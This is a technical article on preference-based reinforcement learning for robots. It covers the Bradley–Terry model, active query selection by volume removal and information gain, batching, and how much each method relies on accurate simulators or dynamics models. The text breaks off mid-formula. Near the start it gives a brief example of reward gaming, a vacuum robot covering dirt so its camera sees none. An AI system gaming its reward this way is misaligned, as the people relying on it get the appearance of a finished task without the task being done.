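# Preference learning for robots that assumes an accurate simulator or dynamics model

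## Learning from comparisons, and what the robot's model is used for

Preference-based reinforcement learning teaches a machine by showing a person two behaviours at a time and asking which is better. A program uses the answers to estimate a reward function, which gives behaviour a numerical score, and then looks for behaviour that scores highly. Two research groups introduced the approach independently in 2011, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) recount in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the same line of work later led to the training of large language models with human feedback. Using the approach on a robot also requires motions for people to compare, and far more trial motions through which the robot learns the task. Many researchers get both from a model of the robot, either equations of motion or a physics simulator. How accurate the model has to be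 depends on what it is used for.

The usual way to set a robot a task is to write the reward function by hand, and this often goes wrong. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give four reasons. First, a robot can collect the reward without doing the job. For example, a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. Second, the reward usually has to both define the goal and guide the learner towards it, and these are hard to balance. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a treatment-planning problem, ought to carry an infinite penalty, but infinite values break the standard algorithms, so the designer picks an arbitrary large number. Fourth, when several objectives compete, the designer has to set their relative weights, though nobody knows the right ones.

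People who demonstrate a task don't have to supply numbers, but demonstrating can be difficult. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that people struggle to demonstrate the motion of an arm with many joints, or an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. To make a comparison, a person only has to recognise good behaviour, which is a large part of why Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* on comparisons.

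But each answer carries very little information. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call preference learning very inefficient because it tries to recover a continuous function of many variables from binary answers. *SPLC* (2026), a paper on robots that move through crowds, still describes continual questioning during training as costly, and says this is why there is interest in learning from data collected beforehand. People often struggle to supply enough accurate answers even with data collected beforehand, so the paper's method generates the answers automatically from evaluation criteria.

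### The vocabulary, and a formula for the answers

When a delivery robot drives down a corridor to a person and stops, its state is its position and speed at one moment, and an action is a motor command. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or the probabilities of the possible next states, from the current state and action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over time, here the whole drive from the far end of the corridor to the stop. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, and a rollout is one run of a policy or of a fixed action sequence, in a model or on the real robot.

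The reward function r(s, a) scores a single state and action, and the sum of these scores over a trajectory is its total reward R. Many methods simplify this by weighting a few measured features of the trajectory, such as stopping distance or duration. A preference query is the question "do you prefer trajectory A or trajectory B?"

To learn from the answers, a program needs some assumption about how they depend on the reward. The prevalent choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

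P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If the totals are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either motion. As the gap widens, the person picks the motion with the higher total more often. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players estimates the probability that one beats the other. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both totals leaves the probabilities the same.

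Fitting the reward then means choosing its parameters so that the formula gives high probability to the answers people actually gave. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [ μ log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) log P(B preferred to A) ]

The sum runs over all answered queries. The label μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and one half if the person called them equally good. Christiano and colleagues also let people say they could not compare two clips, and discarded those pairs.

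In an invented example, a delivery robot stops 0.9 metres from a person after 6 seconds in trajectory A, and 0.4 metres away after 4 seconds in trajectory B. Suppose the current estimate gives 4 points per metre of distance and takes off half a point per second. Then R(A) = 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6 and R(B) = 1.6 − 2.0 = −0.4. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the person chooses A. If she does, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If she chooses B, the loss is about 1.31, and the estimate needs a larger correction. In that case, one gradient step of size 0.1 lowers the value of distance from 4 to about 3.96 points per metre and raises the penalty for time from 0.5 to about 0.65 points per second. The predicted probability of A falls to 0.67. The weights settle as she answers more questions, at least if her answers are reasonably consistent.

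People sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is easy, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This correction lowers the predicted probability of 0.73 to 0.71 and keeps any prediction from rising above 0.95. Many experiments avoid the problem by using a synthetic labeller, a program that answers the queries from a hidden, hand-written reward function. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2022) describes a benchmark whose labeller can be set to make mistakes. Two leading algorithms did well on it when the answers were free of error and much worse when they were noisy, so results from an error-free labeller probably overstate how well a method works.

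Neither the formula nor the loss includes the dynamics, so a program can compute both from recorded trajectories and a list of answers. Wirth and colleagues similarly note that a reward defined on states and actions is independent of the system's dynamics, but the policy that maximises it depends on them. The robot's model is used before the reward is fitted, to produce the trajectories, and again afterwards, when the reward is put to use.

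### What a learner can do with a model

"Model" can mean several things, and what a learner can do depends on which one it has. An analytic model is the dynamics written as explicit equations. A simulator is a program that can be reset and stepped forward to produce trajectories, whether or not the learner has access to its equations. A learned dynamics model, often a neural network, is fitted to recorded transitions and predicts the next state.

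| | Read the equations | Take gradients | Reset to a chosen state | Step forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic model | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator with full access | Sometimes | Only if its makers built it to be differentiable | Yes | Yes |
| Simulator as a closed box | No | No | Only to its standard starting states | Yes |
| Learned dynamics model | No, only fitted parameters | Yes, if it is a neural network | Yes, but predictions far from the recorded data are unreliable | Yes |
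| The robot itself | No | No | Only if someone puts it back | Yes, in real time |

With a differentiable model, a program can use gradients to calculate how much braking slightly harder at each instant would shorten the robot's stopping distance, then adjust the whole action sequence at once. Without gradients, it has to try many action sequences and keep the good ones.

Two trajectories are easier to compare if the robot is reset to the same state before each one. If it approaches a person once from an empty corridor and once from behind a trolley, the rater's answer may reflect the starting position more than the driving. Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no algorithm that could handle preferences between trajectories with different initial states. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues reported that learning worked without resets to arbitrary states, even though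 their clips generally began from different states. Their raters compared hundreds or thousands of clips per task, each a second or two long, which may be why the effect of different starting states averaged out.

A planner is a search procedure that repeatedly calls a model and returns a sequence of actions with a high predicted score, so it does not belong in the table. Even a flawless search can return a useless plan if the model is wrong.

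The term "model-free" is more confusing than any of these. A model-free learning algorithm never predicts the next state itself, but its experience may come entirely from a simulator. "Model-based" is also used inconsistently. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for methods that learn a model, while Wirth and colleagues use it for methods that take the dynamics as given.

A high-fidelity model is accurate enough that behaviour chosen in the model works on the robot. Whether a model qualifies depends on the task. A simulator that ignores wheel slip may be accurate enough for a robot that moves slowly across carpet but far too inaccurate for one that brakes hard on a wet floor. Roboticists call the difference between the model's prediction and the robot's actual motion the reality gap.

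### Four jobs

A model can generate the candidate motions, show them to the person, compute their features or reward, and optimise the final behaviour. Methods differ in which of these tasks they use a model for, and the accuracy they need depends on the task.

Candidates can simply be clips of the robot's practice. Christiano and colleagues took clips from the policy's own rollouts and chose pairs on which several versions of the reward estimate disagreed. Sadigh and colleagues instead computed new pairs that satisfy the equations of motion. Either way, a poor model can waste the person's time, because she may be asked to judge a motion the robot could never make. A candidate has to be possible and different enough from the other to be worth asking about, but it does not have to match exactly what the robot would do.

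When a model is used to display the robot's behavior, it has to show enough for a person to judge. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, assume they can show predicted states to a human, but do not assume any knowledge of the true dynamics. Sometimes people judge the real robot instead. In a 2015 experiment by Kupcsik and colleagues, described by Wirth and colleagues, a seven-joint KUKA arm handed a bottle to people, who then judged the handover. An animation probably could not have shown them whether the release felt comfortable.

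The computed features must describe the motion that the person judged. If the same simulator draws the animation and measures the stopping distance, the measurement matches what she saw, even where the real robot would move differently. Suppose the real robot would have slid further and stopped at 0.5 metres instead of 0.9. Her answer still shows that she prefers 0.9 metres in 6 seconds to 0.4 metres in 4 seconds. Her answer is paired with the wrong features if she watches one motion and the program scores another, for instance when she sees the real robot slide but the learner uses the simulator's 0.9 metres.

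Optimising the final behaviour usually demands the most from the model, partly because it involves a large amount of practice that nobody judges. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment. Model errors also do more harm at this stage, because a planner or learning algorithm searches for high scores and tends to find them where the model errs in the robot's favour. Wirth and colleagues warn that planning can exploit small inaccuracies and return solutions that are not feasible on the real system.

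A rough simulator may be adequate for asking a person which stopping distances they prefer, even though it is too inaccurate for tuning the brakes. In other cases, a team might need a careful simulation of the scene to ask sensible questions, but no simulator for the optimisation, because the robot practises on the real floor.

### The 2023 claim and the 2017 survey

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that the field's existing methods either assume a high-fidelity simulator or an analytic model, or take a model-free approach that requires "extensive, possibly unsafe online environment ...". On this account, a roboticist without an accurate model has to run a half-trained robot for a long time, possibly near people.

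Their introduction divides the methods differently. It describes the model-free methods as the ones that assume a "perfect simulator", and its examples are Christiano and colleagues, a 2018 follow-up on Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues, and PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that needs fewer answers because it reuses old experience. The two accounts are compatible if "assume" can mean either that an algorithm requires a simulator or that it would be impractical without one. The algorithm of Christiano and colleagues doesn't require a simulator, but they were writing about learning systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which few robots could withstand. Their simulator was "perfect" in a rather trivial sense, since they trained and tested in the same one and it never had to match a real robot.

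Six years earlier, Wirth and colleagues had sorted the field more narrowly, by what each algorithm requires the user to know about the transitions between states. Section 3.6 of their survey covers this, as does the survey's overview table, which has fifteen rows, each for one algorithm or a few closely related papers. Six rows list a known transition model as a requirement. These include the planning methods of Zucker, of Jain, and of Gritsenko and Berenson, as well as methods that use the known dynamics to pick the action that leads to the best next state. Two more methods, one by Wilson and colleagues and one by Fürnkranz and colleagues, need either a model or the freedom to start the system in any state. The remaining seven rows don't require a known model. Some have other requirements, such as a policy with a modest number of adjustable parameters or samples collected beforehand, while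 the row for Christiano and colleagues lists no requirements.

Seven of the fifteen algorithms in the table are exceptions to the 2023 claim by Liu and colleagues, though most are weaker exceptions than they appear. The table lists what each algorithm requires in principle, while Liu and colleagues were describing what it takes to use one. Wirth and colleagues note that methods that search directly over policy parameters need, in principle, only a robot that can run the policy, but often need so many runs that researchers assume a simulator anyway.

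Elsewhere, the survey suggests that the claim is too broad. Liu and colleagues count Wilson's method among those that need perfectly known dynamics, but according to the survey it needs only a model or a free choice of starting state. They also count a paper by Wirth and Fürnkranz on learning from annotated games, where the rules determine the next position exactly, so the assumption is no limitation. The survey does support Liu and colleagues on the gap they set out to fill, since it mentions learning the dynamics from recorded transitions as a general option but names no preference-based method that does so. Liu and colleagues themselves cite one such method, published by Novoseller and colleagues in 2020, which worked only in small environments with a finite set of states.

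The handover experiment with the KUKA arm is hard to reconcile with either half of the claim. Kupcsik and colleagues learned a function that scores the policy's parameters directly, so they could improve the policy without predicting any motion or running the arm for every candidate. They used real trajectories only to learn that function. Wirth and colleagues liked the approach for policies with few parameters but doubted that it would work for complex ones. They could not determine how many preferences the experiment had used.

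## Composing questions from known equations of motion

A program that has the robot's equations of motion can design its own questions. It calculates two motions for the person to choose between, and the choice should reveal a lot about what the person wants. Sadigh and colleagues built their 2017 method on this idea, and a line of later work kept most of the method's framework.

### A car that has to stop

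A car travels at 10 m/s and brakes at a constant deceleration a. It stops after 50/a metres, so braking at 5 m/s² takes 10 metres and braking at 2 m/s² takes 25. A passenger wants a short stop but dislikes hard braking. Suppose her cost, which is the negative of her reward, is

cost(a) = w (2/a) + (1 − w)(a/5)

The first term is the stopping distance in units of 25 metres, and the second is the deceleration in units of 5 m/s². The weight w, between 0 and 1, describes how much she cares about distance compared with comfort. The program has to estimate w by having her compare stops.

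Two stops with decelerations a and b cost her the same when

w / (1 − w) = ab / 10

If her w is larger than this, she prefers the harder stop; if it is smaller, she prefers the gentler one. Each pair of stops therefore divides the range of possible weights at one point. Comparing 5 with 2 m/s² gives ab = 10 and divides the range at 0.5. If she picks the harder stop, w must be above 0.5, and the sensible next dividing point is 0.75. Comparing 7.5 with 4 m/s² gives the ab = 30 this requires. If she now picks the gentler stop, w is between 0.5 and 0.75, and comparing 5 with 3.33 m/s² divides that range at 0.625. Ten error-free answers would narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

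With an estimate of w, the program can also work out how hard the car should brake. The cost is lowest at a deceleration of √(10w/(1 − w)), which is about 3.2 m/s² for w = 0.5 and 5.5 m/s² for w = 0.75.

The stopping-distance formula determines which cuts are possible. If the tyres limit braking to 8 m/s², then ab stays below 64 and no pair of stops can cut the range of weights above about 0.86. This does no harm here, because every passenger with a weight above 0.86 wants the car to brake as hard as the tyres allow. It would matter if the same weights were later used in a car with better tyres, or if the 8 m/s² figure were wrong.

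### The general method

A real driving task has several features, and the car can steer and change speed at every moment. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the steps of the 2017 method in detail before changing one of them. They write the dynamics as a function f that gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), v(t) )

Here x is the state of the whole scene, u is the action of the car whose behaviour the person judges, and v represents any other vehicles' actions. The function is deterministic, so the starting state and the actions determine the trajectory.

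The reward is a weighted sum of features, R = w · φ, where φ lists the measured features of a trajectory and w lists their weights. In the driving simulator that Bıyık and Sadigh used, the features describe the distance to the closest lane, the speed, the heading angle and the distance to other vehicles. If ψ is the difference between the features of trajectories A and B, the difference in reward is w · ψ, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

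P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · ψ))

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which trajectory scores higher, so the method restricts weight vectors to length 1 or less.

The program keeps a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best guess. After each answer it applies Bayes' rule:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) × p(w)

Weights that made the answer likely become more probable, and the others less. The resulting distribution over weights soon has no convenient formula, so the program represents it with a sample of weight vectors (1,000 in the 2018 experiments). It draws the sample with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each region of weights in proportion to its probability.

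The program then looks for the next question by solving

max over x(0), v, u_A, u_B of min { E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

where P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w answers "A", and E is the average over the sampled weights. If she answers A, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each w by P(A | w), which removes a fraction 1 − P(A | w) of it. Averaged over all the weights, this is the "volume" that the answer removes. The program can't know which answer she will give, so it scores a question by whichever answer removes less and picks the question with the highest score. Since the two removed volumes add up to one, no question can score above one half.

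If the costs in the braking example are multiplied by ten, the passenger's answers become fairly dependable. Choosing between stops at 5 and 2 m/s², she picks the harder one with probability 0.95 if w is 0.75 and 0.5 if w is 0.5. If all weights between 0 and 1 start out equally likely, either answer removes half the volume. When she picks the harder stop, the probability that w exceeds 0.5 rises from 50 to about 88 per cent. It doesn't reach 100 because she may have chosen by mistake.

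Finding the best possible sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the program picks the best single question each time. Sadigh and colleagues proved a bound on how much worse this can be, which Bıyık and Sadigh state in terms of the volume removed. Picking one question at a time removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy, provided the program asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, if ε is 0.05, the factor is about 3, so 60 questions would be enough to remove at least 95 per cent of the volume that the best strategy removes with 20. The 2018 version of the proof assumes that the dynamics are known, and it ignores errors from sampling the weights and from a search that misses the best question.

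### Where the equations and their gradients enter

The program searches over a starting state and actions. To score a candidate question, it runs the actions through f to get the states, then computes the features from them. Every pair of trajectories it considers therefore obeys the modeled dynamics. Both trajectories begin in the same state, and the other vehicles move the same way in both, so another car doesn't slow down because the robot has cut in front of it. In their experiments, Bıyık and Sadigh fixed those movements in advance to make the trajectories more realistic.

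Gradients make the search practical when there are many actions to choose. The score of a question depends on the features, the features depend on the states, and each state depends on all the actions before it. The effect of an action at time t on the state at a later time T is a product of derivatives of f:

∂x(T)/∂u(t) = [∂f/∂x at T−1] × … × [∂f/∂x at t+1] × [∂f/∂u at t]

The braking example has only one action. The derivative of the stopping distance is −50/a², so at 5 m/s² the distance shrinks at a rate of 2 metres for each extra m/s². Bıyık and Sadigh describe a quasi-Newton optimiser, which uses successive gradients to estimate how the slope is changing and so takes better steps.

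Sampling the weights helps here too, because the program can differentiate an average over 1,000 fixed samples with respect to the actions. It couldn't differentiate through the weight distribution itself, whose shape is unknown.

Using gradients to search for a question is much slower with a closed-box simulator, which doesn't provide derivatives. A five-second manoeuvre with two controls and ten time steps per second has 100 action values, so a pair of trajectories has 200. A program can estimate the gradient by changing each value slightly and running the simulator again, but this takes about 200 extra rollouts at every step of the search.

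### What the driving studies found

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving. It converged to the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively and methods that didn't synthesise them. To measure progress, they compared the estimated weights with the true weights of a simulated person using

m = (w_true · w_estimated) / (|w_true| |w_estimated|)

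This is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and is near 0 when the estimate is unrelated to the true weights. The measure treats all features alike, so an error in the weight on collisions counts no more than an equal error in the weight on speed.

They then ran a user study, and Bıyık and Sadigh report that the preferences learned from its participants were similar to one another. The 2018 study, with ten participants and 150 questions per task, found the same for driving. Bıyık and Sadigh attribute this to the task's features, which mostly describe natural driving. Driving is therefore a weak test of whether the method can learn individual preferences, since one sensible default might have suited nearly everybody.

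Some participants still differed in their preferences. One preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near misses that were acceptable if the car kept its speed. The program remained less certain about these two participants' weights. About 70 questions were enough to produce safe and sensible driving, though the speed was fixed and the program only had to optimise the steering.

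Participants' preferences varied more in the 2018 study's second task, in which a simulated robot tosses a ball towards two baskets. Most people wanted the ball in the green basket, but three preferred the red one. Some preferred a long throw that missed to one that landed in the wrong basket, because the miss was at least an attempt at the right one. The estimates converged reasonably well after about 100 questions, but stayed imprecise for participants who weren't sure how to judge a ball that fell between the baskets.

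The 2018 study took place entirely in simulation. It shows that people can answer the questions and that the weights converge, but not that the resulting steering would work on a real car.

### Ten questions at a time

Computing each question separately is slow. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per question for the driving task and 189 seconds for a simulated swimming robot. At 79 seconds per question, a person answering 150 questions would spend more than three hours waiting.

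Bıyık and Sadigh reduced the wait by preparing ten questions at once from a precomputed pool. For each task, they sampled 500,000 pairs of trajectories, calculated the feature differences once and reused them. The average time per question fell to about 5 seconds for driving and 4 seconds for swimming, so the wait for 150 driving questions would be around 14 minutes. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the pool was ready in advance while the older method ran its continuous search each time. But they argue that the older method would be slow even with a pool, since it has to sample the weights again after every answer.

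Batching takes more questions to reach the same precision, because the program can't use one answer to choose the next question in the batch. In the braking example, ten error-free answers given one at a time narrow the range of w about 1,000-fold. Ten questions chosen together can at best cut the range into eleven equal parts, so the program needs three batches, or 30 questions, to narrow it slightly more than 1,000-fold. But it has to stop and compute only three times instead of ten.

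The questions in a batch also have to differ. The ten highest-scoring pairs at the start of the braking example would all cut the range near 0.5, and ten answers would reveal little more than one. Bıyık and Sadigh tried four ways of filling a batch:

- Greedy selection takes the ten highest-scoring pairs.
- Medoid selection takes the 200 highest-scoring pairs, groups them into ten clusters by their feature differences, and keeps the most central pair from each.
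- Boundary medoid selection does the same but uses only the outermost of the 200 pairs.
- Successive elimination repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs among the 200 and drops the one with the lower score, until ten are left.

Bıyık and Sadigh compared the four methods in an artificial system, repeating the test ten times. Greedy selection did worst and successive elimination did best on average, although its advantage over boundary medoids was not statistically clear. All four beat random questions, and the one-at-a-time method beat all four. This test gives the clearest evidence for successive elimination, but it involved no real motion, because they used the actions themselves as the features to keep the comparison independent of any particular dynamics.

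Results were more mixed on the simulated tasks that involved motion. The one-at-a-time method did poorly on a lunar lander and on the ball-tossing robot. Bıyık and Sadigh thought this was probably because its search got stuck on mediocre questions. A pool avoids that problem because the program can score every pair in it.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker for batches because the proof assumes that only the best question in each batch removes any volume. This multiplies the bound on the number of questions by the batch size, so with batches of ten, the factor of 3 becomes 30. The experiments did much better than this worst case.

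*Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) favors variety when selecting a batch of questions. A determinantal point process gives each possible batch a probability based on the determinant of a matrix, whose entries combine each question's value, still measured by expected volume removal, with its similarity to the others. For two questions of equal value and similarity s, the determinant is proportional to 1 − s², so a batch of two identical questions has zero probability. The tests used a simple linear system and a driving simulator, with randomly generated reward functions instead of people answering the questions. The balance between value and variety was tuned on 100 of these functions and evaluated on another 100.

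With the pool, the program never follows a gradient through the equations, so it needs only a simulator that can run forwards. Bıyık and Sadigh used standard simulators for most of their tasks, and wrote that their algorithms are easy to implement "when appropriate simulators are available". They added that safety-critical systems need further research to make sure the program doesn't evaluate unsafe actions. An unsafe action does no harm in a simulator, but evaluating the same 500,000 pairs on hardware would take a million runs.

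Later work kept the assumption of known dynamics. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) still defines the problem for a fully observable, deterministic system and considers only trajectories that satisfy its dynamics. According to a footnote, this allows comparison with earlier work without major changes. The choice is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but seven years of research on choosing questions therefore did little to test what happens when the same actions lead to different motions.

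### Questions that people can answer

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) identified a flaw in volume removal. The question it scores highest shows the person the same trajectory twice.

If the two trajectories are identical, a person picks each with probability one half, whatever their weights. Either answer then removes half the volume, which is the highest score a question can get. But the answer halves the probability of every set of weights, so the distribution is unchanged once the program rescales it to sum to one. A program can therefore satisfy the convergence guarantee, which depends only on the volume removed, without learning anything.

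Volume removal nevertheless worked in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to weak optimisation. The score has many local peaks, and the optimiser usually stops at one that gives a more informative question than the highest peak would, so a better optimiser could make the method worse.

The flaw appears only if the probabilities of the two answers add up to one, as they do in the Bradley–Terry model. To speed up the sampling of weights, Bıyık and Sadigh replaced P(A | w) with min(1, exp(w · ψ)), and P(B | w) with the corresponding expression. Both expressions equal 1 for identical trajectories, so a program that also used them to score its questions would give an identical pair a score of zero.

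Even when the trajectories differ, volume removal can produce questions that are too hard to answer. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely. Volume removal splits the range in half by having the user choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s, which look the same.

They replaced volume removal with expected information gain:

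gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | w) ]

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is high when the program can't predict the person's answer. The second is high when the answer would be hard to predict even for someone who knew the person's weights, because the person finds the two motions about equally good. The best questions are easy for the person to answer, but the program can't predict which answer she will give.

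In the braking example, comparing 3.2 with 3.1 m/s² cuts the range of w at almost exactly 0.5, and so does comparing 5 with 2 m/s². With the costs multiplied by ten as before, both questions get a volume-removal score of 0.500. But in the first question the passenger chooses between stopping in 15.6 and 16.1 metres, and in the second between 10 and 25 metres. The expected information gain is about 0.002 bits for the first and 0.61 bits for the second.

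In simulations by Bıyık and colleagues, information gain led to faster learning than volume removal. Users also reported that its questions were easier, both in simulation and with a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal and has a similar guarantee, but for information, although the proof assumes that the program picks from a finite set of questions. Since nothing else in the procedure changes, information gain also works with batches. It requires the same knowledge of the dynamics as volume removal, because the program still searches over starting states and action sequences in a fully observable system without randomness.

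Information gain can also determine when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer, and end the session when every remaining question's penalty exceeds its gain. If the penalty in the braking example is 0.1 bits per question, the program should ask the user to compare 5 with 2 m/s² but never 3.2 with 3.1. How well this rule works depends on the penalty, and someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the user's time is worth.

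*A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that both criteria aim to reduce uncertainty about the reward's parameters. Reducing that uncertainty doesn't always change what the robot should do. For example, if the tyres limit braking to 8 m/s², passengers with w = 0.90 and w = 0.95 both want the car to brake at that limit, so a question that helps to tell them apart would not change how the car stops.

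### Richer rewards and other kinds of answer

A weighted sum of features can't describe every preference. Suppose a passenger wants the car to stop about 15 metres from where it starts braking, rather than 10 or 25. If stopping distance is the only feature, a weighted sum has to favour either the shortest stop or the longest. The designer could add a feature such as the difference from 15 metres, but would have to know the preference beforehand.

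*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which trajectories with similar features tend to have similar rewards. When the passenger prefers 15 metres to both 10 and 25, the estimated reward rises near 15 and falls on either side. The estimate remains uncertain at distances she hasn't judged, and the program uses this uncertainty to choose its next question, which helps to limit the number of questions. With a weighted sum, an answer about short stops also informs the estimate for long ones. Here its influence fades with distance, so the program may need more answers to cover a large range of features. The features are still measured from the model's trajectories, so they are only as accurate as the model.

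Another way to ask fewer questions is to begin with a demonstration. Palan and colleagues used people's demonstrations to set the initial distribution over the weights and to guide the composition of queries, and ran a user study with 15 participants and a Fetch robot, whose arm has seven joints. In the braking example, a driver who brakes at 5 m/s² would be acting optimally if w were about 0.71, so the program could concentrate its first questions around that value instead of starting at 0.5. To get 0.71 from 5 m/s², the program needs the equation for stopping distance, because it has to work out which other stops the driver could have made.

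However, a demonstration can misrepresent how a person wants an autonomous car to drive. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) recorded how people drove in a simulator and later asked them to compare several unlabeled driving styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own and wrongly believed that it was theirs. A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² may therefore want an autonomous car to brake at 3 m/s². If the initial distribution gives some probability to lower weights, the driver's later answers can correct it, but a very narrow distribution would take many questions to correct.

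Basu also asked people which feature was most responsible for each choice, to try to learn more from each comparison. In simulation, this extra question led to much faster learning than comparisons alone, and most participants in a user study preferred the resulting driving. Letting people skip the question when they were unsure helped further, but this worked less well when the program also used the skips as data.

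Some preferences change during a drive. In one of Basu's examples, a passenger is happy to let another car merge, but gets frustrated by how it behaves and then wants to overtake it. With ordinary comparisons, the two answers would look inconsistent. Basu instead asked a series of connected questions, chosen from a fixed set of 10,000 driving queries, and estimated separate weights for each mood. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) covers the same approach and also selects questions from a database. The approach worked well with simulated people whose moods did differ. The evidence from real people is weaker, because Basu didn't find significantly different weights for the two moods of individual participants.

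### Choosing a way to generate questions, and signs of trouble

Whether to compute new pairs or draw them from a pool depends mostly on the model and on how long the person can wait.

| Source of the pairs | What the model has to provide | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous search with gradients | Equations that the program can differentiate | Can fine-tune a pair to make almost any cut the dynamics allow | Slow between questions, and may stop at a mediocre pair |
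| Continuous search by trial and error | A simulator that the program can reset and run | Needs no derivatives | Many rollouts for each question |
| Precomputed pool | A simulator, used once beforehand | Fast, and someone can check the motions in advance | May lack the right pair, and needs rebuilding if the model changes |

A pool is adequate when there are few features. If a program draws pairs of decelerations at random between 1 and 8 m/s², two or three in every hundred cut the range of w within 0.005 of 0.75. With more features, good pairs are rarer because they have to differ in the right combination of features. Gradients are then more useful, provided the equations are accurate and smooth. The equations are often neither accurate nor smooth when a gripper makes contact with an object, because a tiny change in an action can determine whether the two touch.

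Near-identical pairs are the easiest sign of trouble to spot, because a program can measure the difference in features before showing a pair to anyone. If the features differ but people keep calling the motions equal, the features may be poorly scaled, or the difference may be too small to see in the animation. Bıyık and colleagues allow "About Equal" as an answer so that people don't have to guess. Choosing pairs by information gain usually helps more than setting a minimum difference by hand, since people can still be unsure which motion they prefer when the features differ greatly.

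If the search returns very different questions from different initial guesses, it is probably getting stuck in local optima. Running it several times and keeping the best result is an easy fix, but only if the criterion gives its highest score to a useful question. With volume removal, a more thorough search may lead to a pair of identical trajectories.

Sometimes the distribution over the weights stops narrowing even though the questions look reasonable. Repeating a few earlier questions can help find the cause. If the person changes her answers, she may be indifferent or tired. If she gives the same answers and no set of weights fits them all, she probably cares about something that the features don't measure, such as how suddenly the car begins to brake.

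Another useful check is whether the questions repeatedly include motions at the model's limits, such as a stop at exactly 8 m/s². This can be legitimate, because extreme motions often differ most and are easy to compare. But models are often least reliable at their limits, so a person who chooses the hardest stop may be choosing one that the real car can't make.

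## Comparing planned motions when the robot and scene are known

A robot arm carrying a bowl of water across a table can take many paths without hitting anything, but some go over a laptop and others tilt the bowl. A motion planner, a program that searches for a path from a start to a goal, normally considers only collisions. Some researchers therefore have the planner produce several candidate paths and ask a person to rank or correct them. A program then fits a cost function to the person's responses, and the planner uses that function to plan again.

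Unlike the methods in the previous section, these don't calculate a pair of motions to make each answer as informative as possible. The models they need also differ, describing mostly shapes and positions rather than forces. That may be why some of these methods ran on real robots so early.

### How a planner finds a path

A configuration is the list of all the arm's joint angles. Trying every configuration is impractical, since an arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint has ten million configurations. A rapidly-exploring random tree (RRT) samples them instead. The planner picks a random configuration, finds the nearest one already in the tree, and adds a short step from there towards the random one, provided the arm wouldn't touch anything on the way. It repeats this until a branch reaches the goal. A bidirectional version grows a second tree from the goal and joins the two.

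For every step, the planner works out where the parts of the arm would be and whether they would overlap with an object. This requires the arm's dimensions and the shape and position of everything nearby, but no masses, friction or motor strengths. The general dynamics of the previous section shrink to

q(t+1) = q_planned(t+1)

where q is the configuration. In other words, the planner takes for granted that the arm reaches each configuration in the plan. Some versions of the algorithm also handle speeds and forces, but they have to search a larger space.

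### Footholds for a walking robot

*An Optimization Approach to Rough Terrain Locomotion* (Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues, 2010) describes a planner for LittleDog, a small four-legged robot. The planner chose footholds and the body motions needed to use them. Its layers exchanged plans, cost estimates and "certificates" that the lower layers could carry out what a higher layer had planned.

Such a planner needs costs to tell good footholds from bad ones, and tuning them by hand is laborious. Zucker and colleagues reduced the work with inverse optimal control, which infers costs from a person's choices. Wirth and colleagues classify the feedback as preferences between states, so the person compares two situations rather than two whole walks. They list the method among those that fit the weights with a ranking support vector machine, whose loss for one answer is

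loss = max(0, 1 − d)

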